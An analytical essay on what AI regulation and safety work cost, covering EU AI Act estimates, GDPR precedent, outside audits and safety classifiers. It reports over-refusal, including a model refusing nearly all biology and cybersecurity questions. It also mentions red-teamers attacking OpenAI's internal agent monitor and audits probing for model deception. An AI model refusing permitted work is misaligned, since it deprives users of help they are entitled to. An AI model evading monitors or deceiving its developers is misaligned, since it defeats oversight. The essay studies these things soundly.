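In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), published a much larger estimate. ITIF is a pro-industry US think tank whose donors include large technology companies. Mueller also wrote in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that the act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with 'warnings'* (2021) advised readers to check who sits on such think tanks' boards before trusting their reports. CEPS had interests too, since it had worked for the Commission and was defending its own study.

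The €31 billion figure can be reconstructed from that study's high-growth projection for the EU, which adds up to €31.3 billion over 2021 to 2025 if every AI system has to comply and no firm already does any of the work. With 10% of systems covered and the study's allowance for existing practice, the total falls to €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with assessments.

CEPS's rebuttal, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), called the €31 billion figure a gross exaggeration because it counted all AI systems instead of 10% of them and made no allowance for existing practice. Coverage accounts for nearly all of the difference, since counting only 10% of systems divides the cost by 10, while allowing for existing practice divides the rest by only 1.3.

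Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary and that sectors making up 35% of the economy were exposed to the high-risk rules. The 35% share doesn't support his headline figure, because 35% of €31 billion is only €11 billion. Using it also treats every AI system in those sectors as high-risk. In education, the act applies to software that assesses students or decides who gets a place, as CEPS pointed out, so a university's spam filter would not count.

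The 10% figure is also poorly supported. The Commission expected 5% to 15%, and Renda and colleagues wrote that the true proportion was unknown. In 2023 the German institute appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems that companies might use, under a draft of the act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not decide about the other 40%. The proportion also depends on what counts as AI. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) complained in *More Than Meets The AI* that the draft's definition covered a broad range of ordinary software, and legislators later narrowed it.

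If European firms spend €10 billion on AI and full compliance adds 17%, the cost of compliance depends on the two disputed assumptions as follows.

| Share of spending that is high-risk | Firms already do nothing | Firms already do half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €85 million | €42.5 million |
| 10% | €170 million | €85 million |
| 35% | €595 million | €297.5 million |

The largest figure is 14 times the smallest, although the cost of bringing one system into line is the same throughout.

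Mueller's best argument was his reply to the Commission's claim that companies already had to make their products accurate and robust to sell them. He said this "undermines the need for the law". He was right that costs and benefits are linked, because if firms already do half of the required work, only the other half of the benefits can be credited to the law. The Commission answered that people's safety and rights should not depend on companies' good will, which is a fair reason to have a law even if most firms behave well. But then the benefits come from the firms that don't behave well, and those firms pay close to the full cost.

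Compliance costs can also be low because companies have abandoned products. Some companies told Renda and colleagues that they might stop making high-risk systems to avoid the expense. They would then have no compliance costs, but their customers would lose the product. ITIF (2021) acknowledged that its €31 billion estimate left out losses of this kind, such as investment that never happens.

### Rules for the largest models

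The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with them would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in each model. The estimate was for the European Parliament's version of the rules, the most demanding one under negotiation at the time. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted stricter rules for these models and presented the low figures as a reason to adopt them.

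The Future Society estimated compliance costs for a model trained with 10^24 computing operations, about a twentieth of what it assumed for OpenAI's GPT-4. It budgeted €362,500 for five extra staff to test the model for three months, €101,000 for outside evaluators, and €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system. It put the total investment in such a model at €61 million. For a model trained with a hundred times as much computing, it estimated that compliance costs would rise to only €1.4 million while the investment would reach €2 billion, so compliance would be a smaller percentage of the investment.

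Renda and colleagues, by contrast, scaled compliance costs with the price of the system. The Future Society treats GPT-4 as an investment of €457 million. Bringing it into compliance would cost €79 million by Renda and colleagues' method, but only about €1 million by the Future Society's estimate. A nearly fixed cost is much more plausible for models of this size, since €79 million would employ almost 400 people for a year at the €200,000 salary the Future Society assumes for legal and operations staff.

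The percentages are too low because the denominator includes the full price of the chips, which a company can keep using after it has trained the model. Counting only a tenth of GPT-4's hardware costs would raise compliance from 0.22% of the total to 1.2%. The estimate also includes the cost of a second evaluation when a model fails the first, but not the cost of repairing the model or launching it late. Still, large errors in the estimate would not change the conclusion. If the direct cost were a hundred times higher, at about €140 million per model, it would be less than 1% of what Anthropic spent in the first nine months of 2026.

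### Staff training

Training is a minor item in the 2021 study. It allows eight hours per system for training in human oversight. When a firm sets up a quality management system, the study also allows half an hour of training per employee, which costs €1,600 for a firm of 100. The final act added a much wider duty. Since February 2025, companies that develop AI systems or use them at work have had to make sure that their staff understand these systems well enough, whether or not the systems are high-risk.

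The duty to train employees could easily cost a large employer more than the high-risk rules. Two hours of training for each of 10,000 employees, at €32 an hour, would cost €640,000, which is more than the study's estimate for twenty high-risk systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes a Commission proposal to remove this duty from companies and have governments encourage training instead. Companies that want their employees to use AI well would presumably keep most of the training, so removing the duty would save them less than the training now costs.

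### The delay and the promised savings

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation moved the date for stand-alone systems to December 2, 2027. Systems inside regulated products have until August 2028, according to a Korean news report, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026).

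Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would take effect in 2022, so the five years covered by the €31 billion and €2.4 billion figures have passed without any of the high-risk duties coming into force. Companies spent money preparing for those duties, but nobody seems to have added it up.

Postponement by itself saves a firm very little. At a discount rate of 3%, delaying a €29,277 payment by sixteen months saves about €1,100 in today's money. Firms save more on systems they retire before the deadline, and nothing on work they have already done. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, describes the Commission's original proposal as changing timing and procedure while leaving the main duties alone. Raposo (2026), who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the adopted changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and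 a Frozen Problem*.

The European Commission (2025) announced that its package to simplify rules on AI, data and cybersecurity could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Simpler AI Act documentation for small and medium-sized companies would contribute €225 million a year, according to eeNews Europe. The package's much larger projected saving of €150 billion a year has little to do with AI. It would come from digital "business wallets" for dealing with officials and other firms, and the Commission says it depends on every company adopting one.

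The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, calls these estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings. The estimates are also hard to reconcile with the Commission's position in 2021, because relaxing the requirements can't save firms much if they would do most of the required work anyway.

Writers still cite the old figures. 송 gives the cost as about €29,300 per system a year, which is evidently the 2021 estimate. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives €23,850 to €40,400 and attributes this range to the Commission. The range is not among the 2021 study's results, and it is hard to use without knowing which tasks and wages it includes.

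### California's estimates

California's privacy regulator lowered its own cost forecast by narrowing a rule. In 2024 it proposed regulations on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. Its official assessment estimated that they would cost about 52,000 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, or roughly $67,000 each. In May 2025, after business groups objected, the regulator narrowed its definition of automated decision-making to mainly cover software that replaces human judgment in important decisions. The news site CalMatters reported that the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules fell from $834 million to $143 million and that 90% of the businesses originally covered no longer had to comply.

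The total cost fell by 83% and the number of affected businesses by 90%, so the average cost rose by about 70% for the remaining businesses, which are presumably the heavier users of such software. Much of the saving comes with a loss of protection for people whose cases fall outside the new definition, who no longer get the notices and the right to opt out that the first draft would have given them.

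An earlier assessment in California shows how much a cost estimate can depend on the baseline. In 2019 consultants to the state estimated that businesses would initially spend up to $55 billion to comply with its new consumer privacy law. They estimated that the regulations putting the law into practice would cost between $467 million and $16.5 billion over a decade. Both estimates could be right, because the law would have imposed most of the cost even without the regulations.

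### How earlier forecasts turned out

Economists have checked some older cost forecasts against later evidence, mostly for environmental and workplace rules. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) covers 28 rules, most of them American. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

Forecasts of the cost per unit, such as per ton of pollution removed, showed no such bias for rules from the US environmental and workplace safety agencies. The errors were mostly in quantities, because forecasters misjudged what firms would have done without the rule and some firms did not fully comply. In those cases the benefits will usually have fallen short of forecasts too. The dispute over the AI Act fits this pattern, since almost the whole gap between cost estimates comes from the number of systems they assume are covered.

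Estimates of unit costs were consistently too high for rules that worked through economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, partly because firms found cheaper methods than expected. The AI Act mostly prescribes procedures, which leaves firms less room to find such savings. But language models can now draft much of the documentation that the 2021 study covered, so its estimate of 343 staff hours per system may well be too high.

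Later research has made it less certain that forecasts tend to overestimate costs. OMB reviewed 47 federal rules in 2005 and found that agencies tended to overestimate costs, and benefits even more. The economist David Simpson argued in 2014 that comparing predicted with actual costs can suggest a bias where none exists. Suppose a forecaster predicts that two rules will cost $100 million each, and they turn out to cost $50 million and $150 million. The forecasts are right on average, but the ratios of predicted to actual cost are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33. The samples are also small and include only rules that somebody chose to study. Large underestimates do happen, as with the cost of US audits of companies' financial controls.

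### What the GDPR did

The closest precedent for the AI Act is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It too applies across industries, requires records and risk assessments, and sets fines as a share of a company's turnover. In 2012 the European Commission forecast that replacing many national laws with one would save businesses €2.3 billion a year. But in 2013 Christensen and colleagues estimated that the average small or medium-sized firm would pay €3,000 to €7,200 more each year.

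Surveys have not settled who was right. Renda and colleagues collected several, including one from 2019 which found that about half of small businesses had spent between €1,000 and €50,000 on the GDPR and another 18% had spent more. A Dublin survey found that nine in ten small and medium-sized firms had spent around €5,000. DataGrail, which sells privacy software, reported that 74% of such firms had spent over $100,000. The surveys covered different firms, and few companies keep separate accounts of their privacy spending. Still, the Commission's promise of savings looks too optimistic.

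Researchers have measured the GDPR's indirect effects more carefully, usually by comparing European firms with similar American ones before and after the law took effect in 2018. Demirer and colleagues (2024) used records from a cloud computing provider and found that European firms cut the data they stored by 26% relative to American firms. They estimated that the law had made data about 20% more expensive to use. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that the number of venture capital deals for European technology firms fell by about 26% relative to the US. Janßen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that about a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR, while the number of new ones fell by half.

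The Center for Data Innovation (2019) warned of lower venture investment and weaker competition in online advertising. It was an interested party, but later research supports both warnings. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after the GDPR took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated.

Not all of these losses are costs to society. The GDPR was meant to make firms hold less personal data, and many of the apps that disappeared had few users. The missing new apps are more likely to be a real cost, because some of them might have become popular. A standard cost model would count none of these losses, because it prices only the hours that firms spend on compliance. The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to far fewer firms than the GDPR does, so the total losses of this kind should be smaller,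 although a start-up whose only product is high-risk would face the full effect.

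## What audits and outside evaluations cost

An outside evaluator tests an AI company's models, and an auditor also checks whether the company's statements about its safety practices are true. Auditors' work should be easier to price than the hours firms spend on the AI Act's paperwork, because auditors send invoices. Those invoices leave out what the company itself has to do, which includes answering questions, supplying computing power, letting outsiders see its secrets and sometimes delaying a product until the results arrive.

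### The fee and the costs around it

| Cost | Who bears it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fee | The company, a donor or a government | An invoice or a grant |
| Company's staff time | The company | Usually none, unless staff keep timesheets |
| Computing power for tests | Usually the company | Job logs, but no market price |
| Secure access | Both sides | Receipts for equipment, but not engineers' time |
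| Release held for results | The company and its customers | None in the accounts |

The unrecorded costs can easily exceed the fee. Anthropic said after its early work with outside evaluators that it had needed to provide a lot of scientific and engineering support, but it did not say what this support cost. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 for six weeks' work, and 20 of the company's employees each spend a fifth of their time helping. That is 24 weeks of staff time, or about $460,000 if an employee costs $1 million a year. If the company also delays the model's release by a week and loses $50 million in sales, the delay costs about fifty times as much as the fee and staff time together. Tests that run alongside the company's own launch preparations avoid this cost.

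Companies often give evaluators free use of a model, so neither side records the computing power as a cost of the audit. The list price is a poor guide to what the company gives up, because tests on idle chips cost little more than the electricity, while tests at busy times may displace paying customers.

Evaluators with access to secrets also become targets for thieves. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) increased its spending on security after two incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole an access key for public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information got out.

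Security costs most when a test requires a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposal for a larger US evaluation center, suggests hosting weights in a facility that could withstand attacks by foreign governments. It cites an estimate that such testing needs only 128 to 512 advanced chips. Even at $50,000 each, 512 chips would cost about $26 million, while FAS puts the center's total set-up cost at $155 million to $275 million. Evaluators who work on the company's premises avoid much of this expense because the weights stay there.

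### Four levels of assurance

The price of an audit depends on how much the auditor accepts without checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) and gives a rough cost for each.

| Level | Length | What the company provides | What the auditor does | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of one model, and a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities and interviews key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
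| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, and staff from several departments | Repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the released one | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, training data, decisions and staff | Follows training runs and releases as they happen | Several million dollars a year |
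| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs of all computing, and inspections without warning | Tests hardware and looks for deliberate deception, using several independent teams | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's word. The audit might find that a model gave no reliable help with new cyberattacks during three weeks of testing, but it would not detect a company ignoring its own written procedures. An AAL-2 auditor could detect that in the areas it samples, and could also catch a company that published only its favorable test results. An AAL-3 audit should expose most deliberate concealment. AAL-4 draws on arms control and might let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement.

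Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. Several of them work for organizations that sell or carry out evaluations, so they know the prices well but also have an interest in more auditing.

The cost figures are offered "with very high uncertainty" and without a calculation that others could repeat. It is also unclear whether they include the company's own costs. The AAL-1 figure is plausible as an estimate of the auditor's costs. It is well above the €101,000 that The Future Society allowed for outside evaluators and far above the 2021 study's €23,000 for a conformity assessment under the AI Act, but those jobs were smaller.

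The $5 million figure for the two highest levels looks too low. If each auditor costs $350,000 a year, it pays for about 14 people, which isn't many for several teams watching every major decision at a company with thousands of employees. The company's own costs could be much larger. For example, if tamper-evident logging slowed Anthropic's computers by 0.1%, the company would lose about $10 million of capacity a quarter at its recent rate of spending.

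### The arrangements of late 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied equipment and workspace. METR will publish its own findings, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data and details of how its models work.

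Anthropic does not seem to have published a price for this arrangement, but the labor of six people would cost $2.1 million a year at $350,000 each, or $6 million at $1 million each. Shorter projects cost much less. According to METR's list of updates, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Their combined six weeks of work would cost about $40,000 at the lower rate and $115,000 at the higher one. These figures leave out the time OpenAI's engineers spent explaining the system and then fixing it.

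Redactions can reduce what the public gets for this money. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe much of what was missing, but outsiders have to take more of its reasoning on trust.

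Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives a much larger figure. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and Accenture's staff will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, dozens of times the estimate for even the most demanding audit, so it can't be an ordinary audit fee. "Building capacity" could include hiring, training, software and computing power, some of which may later serve other customers. The $1 billion is also an expectation, and what happened to OpenAI's 20% pledge is a reason not to count the money until it is spent.

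OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it pays them, or how much. METR now works inside two competing companies, so it doesn't have to learn everything twice, but both companies have more reason to worry about leaks, which Brundage and colleagues list among the risks of sharing auditors.

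Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Six audits would cost about $2 million to $4 million in total at AAL-1, and at least $6 million at AAL-2. The companies could easily afford either, but competition for the few qualified auditors in the same month may well push up fees. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the first contracts may have to leave open what the auditors will check. The deadline may add little to costs at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already brought in evaluators.

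### Who pays the auditor

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Brundage and colleagues want fees that do not depend on results, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. At AAL-3, they say, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm that audited only AI companies could hardly meet that standard. If its only clients were the six companies in the White House agreement and each paid the same, each would provide about 17% of the firm's income.

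Accenture passes this test easily, since $200 million is about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. But it has other ties to Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, and a damaging report on Claude could make that work harder to sell. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, though it says that pooled or government funding would be better and that no such system exists yet.

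There is good evidence from another industry that how auditors are paid matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment method.

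METR relies on donors and declines payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Donor funding reduces the pressure companies can put on METR but does not remove it, because METR still needs them to grant access. A company that disliked METR's findings could decline to renew that access.

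### What public evaluators spend

The published budgets of government evaluators give a second measure of what outside scrutiny costs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has about $15 million for fiscal year 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is a year's share of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The president's budget request for 2027 would raise the total to $27 million.

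The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the government's AI Action Plan assigns to it. A minimal version that ran basic tests and wrote baseline standards would cost $26 million. IFP listed the tasks, estimated how many people each would take, and priced technical staff at about $350,000 a year including overheads.

| Part of the $84 million | Yearly cost |
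|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running tests and monitoring AI progress | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, other overheads, contractors and computing power | About $32 million |

IFP published its spreadsheet, so others can repeat its calculation, which isn't possible for most estimates in this field. But the staff numbers are still judgments, and IFP wants a larger CAISI. IFP's estimate allows only about $6 million a year for computing power, an amount Anthropic's safety research probably uses in less than two days. CAISI can manage with so little partly because testing a model takes far less computing than training one, and partly because companies can supply access themselves. When they do, some of the cost of public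 testing appears only in the companies' own accounts.

FAS estimated a similar range, $67 million to $155 million a year, for a center with emergency duties and its own secure computers, plus the set-up cost. The UK's AI Security Institute started with £100 million and has since put its funding at £66 million a year, or about $88 million. IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's effort as a share of total government spending. But the US federal government spends about four times as much as the UK government, so the £66 million figure would imply roughly $350 million. IFP may have used a broader figure for the UK, such as one that includes computing power.

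These budgets are evidence of what it costs to keep a team that can check companies' claims, whether it examines two models a year or twenty, but none of them gives the price of an audit. Less than a fifth of IFP's $84 million is for running tests and monitoring progress, and a test suite that takes a year to build can be used on many models afterwards.

### What happened with audits of financial controls

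The Sarbanes-Oxley Act brought a large, sudden expansion of compulsory auditing to American companies. Congress passed it in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and elsewhere. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their financial controls, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor examine those controls.

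In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, forecast that the managers' assessment would cost an average of $91,000 per company a year, excluding the auditor's fee. Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, then surveyed 217 companies about the first year and found an average cost of $4.36 million.

| First-year cost in the survey | Average per company |
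|---|---|
| Company's own staff | $1.34 million |
| Consultants, software and other outside help | $1.72 million |
| Auditor's fee for examining the controls | $1.30 million |

Excluding the auditor's fee, the average cost was $3.06 million, about 34 times the SEC's forecast. The sample explains part of the gap, since the surveyed companies averaged $5 billion in revenue and the forecast covered thousands of small firms. But a separate survey for the largest accounting firms found that even companies worth between $75 million and $700 million spent more than $1 million on average. The SEC had also badly underestimated the work. Many companies had never written down how their controls operated, and auditors who did not yet know what their new regulator would accept tested nearly everything.

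Costs then fell. The association's later surveys gave averages of $3.8 million for the second year and $2.9 million for the third, although different companies answered each time. In 2007 regulators told auditors to concentrate on the controls whose failure could seriously distort the accounts. An SEC study in 2009 found that the average cost for companies subject to the outside audit had dropped from $2.87 million to $2.33 million after that change. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that companies' audit fees still rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they first became subject to the requirement.

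The auditor's fee was only 30% of the first-year cost. If AI audits had the same proportions, a $1 million audit at AAL-2 would cost the company about $3.4 million in total, not counting the cost of any release delay. This estimate is rough at best, but it is probably closer to the true cost than the fee alone. The first audits under the White House agreement could also be unusually expensive for the same reasons as in 2004, when the standards were new and everyone needed auditors at once.

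The later fall in the cost of financial audits is a weaker guide to what AI audits will cost. Thousands of companies needed much the same financial audit every year, so accounting firms could spread the cost of learning over many clients. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they change those models every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, but add that auditors may need more computing power as the risks grow, which could cancel the saving. Financial audits also rarely delay a product, and a leaked list of accounting controls would be of little use to a competitor.

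Financial auditors also have a clear standard to check against, because accounting rules define a correct set of accounts. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI has no equivalent standard for the risk of losing control of a system. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about it are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra, who works with METR, thinks outsiders should spend less effort on verifying claims and more on producing evidence, as scientists do, and should publish as much of it as they can.

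This objection applies less to audits of procedure. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether it released a model that had failed them, even if nobody is sure that the tests measure the right thing. The auditor can also quote a price in advance. An investigation into whether a model would deceive its developers has no obvious end point, so whoever pays for it has to decide how much to spend before knowing how much would be enough.

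## What safeguards cost in computing and usefulness

The costs of safeguards are easier to measure than those of research or audits, because engineers can switch many safeguards off. A company can send the same requests to the same model with and without a safeguard, then compare the computing bills and the number of harmless requests left unanswered. The model without the safeguard provides a measured baseline. These are the best-measured costs of AI safety work, but they are still hard to express in money.

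### The alignment tax and its parts

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the alignment tax as what developers give up by building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one, including time, computing power and performance. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to use an unaligned system. In the worst case, aligning a system removes all of its performance.

Experimenters usually measure only the lost performance. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a subtraction:

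tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training)

Here Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests. A model that scores 80 before safety training and 77 after it has a tax of 3 points. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses a measure closer to what users notice, which is how much less useful the model is on harmless requests. It compares the model with an unaligned model answering in the same language. Otherwise, a model that had always been weak in Swahili would seem to have lost that ability through safety training.

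Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development costs and time to deployment. A finer division separates extra training, extra computing for each request, slower answers, refusals of harmless requests, and lost abilities. When the safeguard is a separate program, engineers can measure the extra computing, delay and refusals by turning it off. They can measure lost abilities only if they have kept a version of the model without the safety training. Neither comparison measures the cost of the extra training. That figure has to come from the company's records, and the same spending often also makes the model more useful.

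### Losses on standard tests

InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained from human feedback in 2022, did worse than the original on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training.

OpenAI reported that the extra training for its largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Researchers and the workers who judged answers cost more than the computing. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT's whole development cost, including these people, was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's. He added that most of this cost does not depend on the size of the model, so the percentage should be lower for a larger one.

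Most of OpenAI's customers nevertheless preferred InstructGPT, so the same training lowered scores on some tests and made the model much more useful. Whether to call the result a tax depends on the baseline. Compared with raw GPT-3, which few customers would want, InstructGPT was an improvement for most uses. A better baseline for measuring how much safety training reduces usefulness is a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones. Anthropic makes such models for its own tests, but outsiders can rarely use them.

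Later results vary with the training method. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a sacrifice that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues found that safer models lost more general ability. "Inevitably" is too strong, since Leike notes that alignment training sometimes raises test scores. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added synthetic text to a model's original training data instead of relying only on later corrections, and found a marginal effect on general abilities. A company could use these experiments to rank training methods, but not to get a single figure for the safety tax to put in its budget.

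Leike proposed converting lost performance into computing, which has a price. If an aligned model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match the unaligned model, it needs 100% more computing, so the tax is 100%. In his second example, the model needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, and he puts the tax at 40%. It should be 30% (3 × 10%), because one of those attempts would have been necessary anyway. The conversion works when a model has become slightly worse at arithmetic, but not when it refuses a request, because a model that refuses once will often refuse on every attempt.

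### The computing cost of screening

Many companies also screen users' questions and the model's answers, usually with a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks exchanges it labels dangerous. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested two on Anthropic's models, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Their prototype refused about 44% of traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

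Readers can check the second figure using list prices. The average exchange in a sample of 1,000 had 19,323 tokens (word fragments) of input and 607 of output. The guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at the time, so the exchange cost 6.7 cents. The classifiers came from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and had to process each token once, at $0.80 per million, which adds 1.6 cents, or about 24%.

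Nearly all of the 1.6 cents pays for reading the input. For a request with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output, the overhead would be about 11%, so the published 23.7% applies only to Anthropic's mix of requests. List prices also include a profit margin. If Anthropic earned a larger margin on the small model than on the big one, the classifiers' real cost was lower than 23.7%.

Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38% rate of extra refusals on 5,000 conversations. That is only 19 refusals, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.6% because of sampling error. The range of weapons covered makes a larger difference. When they applied the improved method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

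A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs.

| Design | Computing, as a share of the older system's | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8% | 0.036% |
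| Probe first, larger classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe in the last design applies a simple formula to numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. In their system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier and cleared the rest.

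The table's percentages are shares of the compute used by the older system, not by the model. If the older system still added 23.7% to the model's compute, the newest would add 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. This is consistent with Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which reports an overhead of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0.

Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but that comparison overstates the improvement. In Cunningham and colleagues' own table, the older system refused 0.073% of requests, so the fall was about a third. The newest system refuses slightly more requests than the two designs before it and is a little less accurate, but it uses much less computing. The 0.05% is the share of all requests that the system flagged during a month when it ran in the background. Some of those requests presumably deserved a refusal, so the rate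 of false refusals was lower.

These figures don't measure how long users wait. Sharma and colleagues required that answers still start promptly and appear word by word, and they designed the output classifier to check the text as the model writes it. But their 23.7% figure is a computing cost and doesn't include any extra time users spend waiting.

### Refusals on a more capable model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader safeguards. Classifiers sent most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed as well as Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of vetted users.

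The 5% was concentrated among a few kinds of users. Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Vals AI scored the model once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once counting each refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

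Neither score shows the full effect of the safeguards on performance, because both come from the guarded model. The 93.18% includes answers from Opus 4.8, and the right comparison would be with Mythos 5, which outside testers could not use. Results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, hint at how much switching to Opus 4.8 lowers performance. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, which would explain some of the gap.

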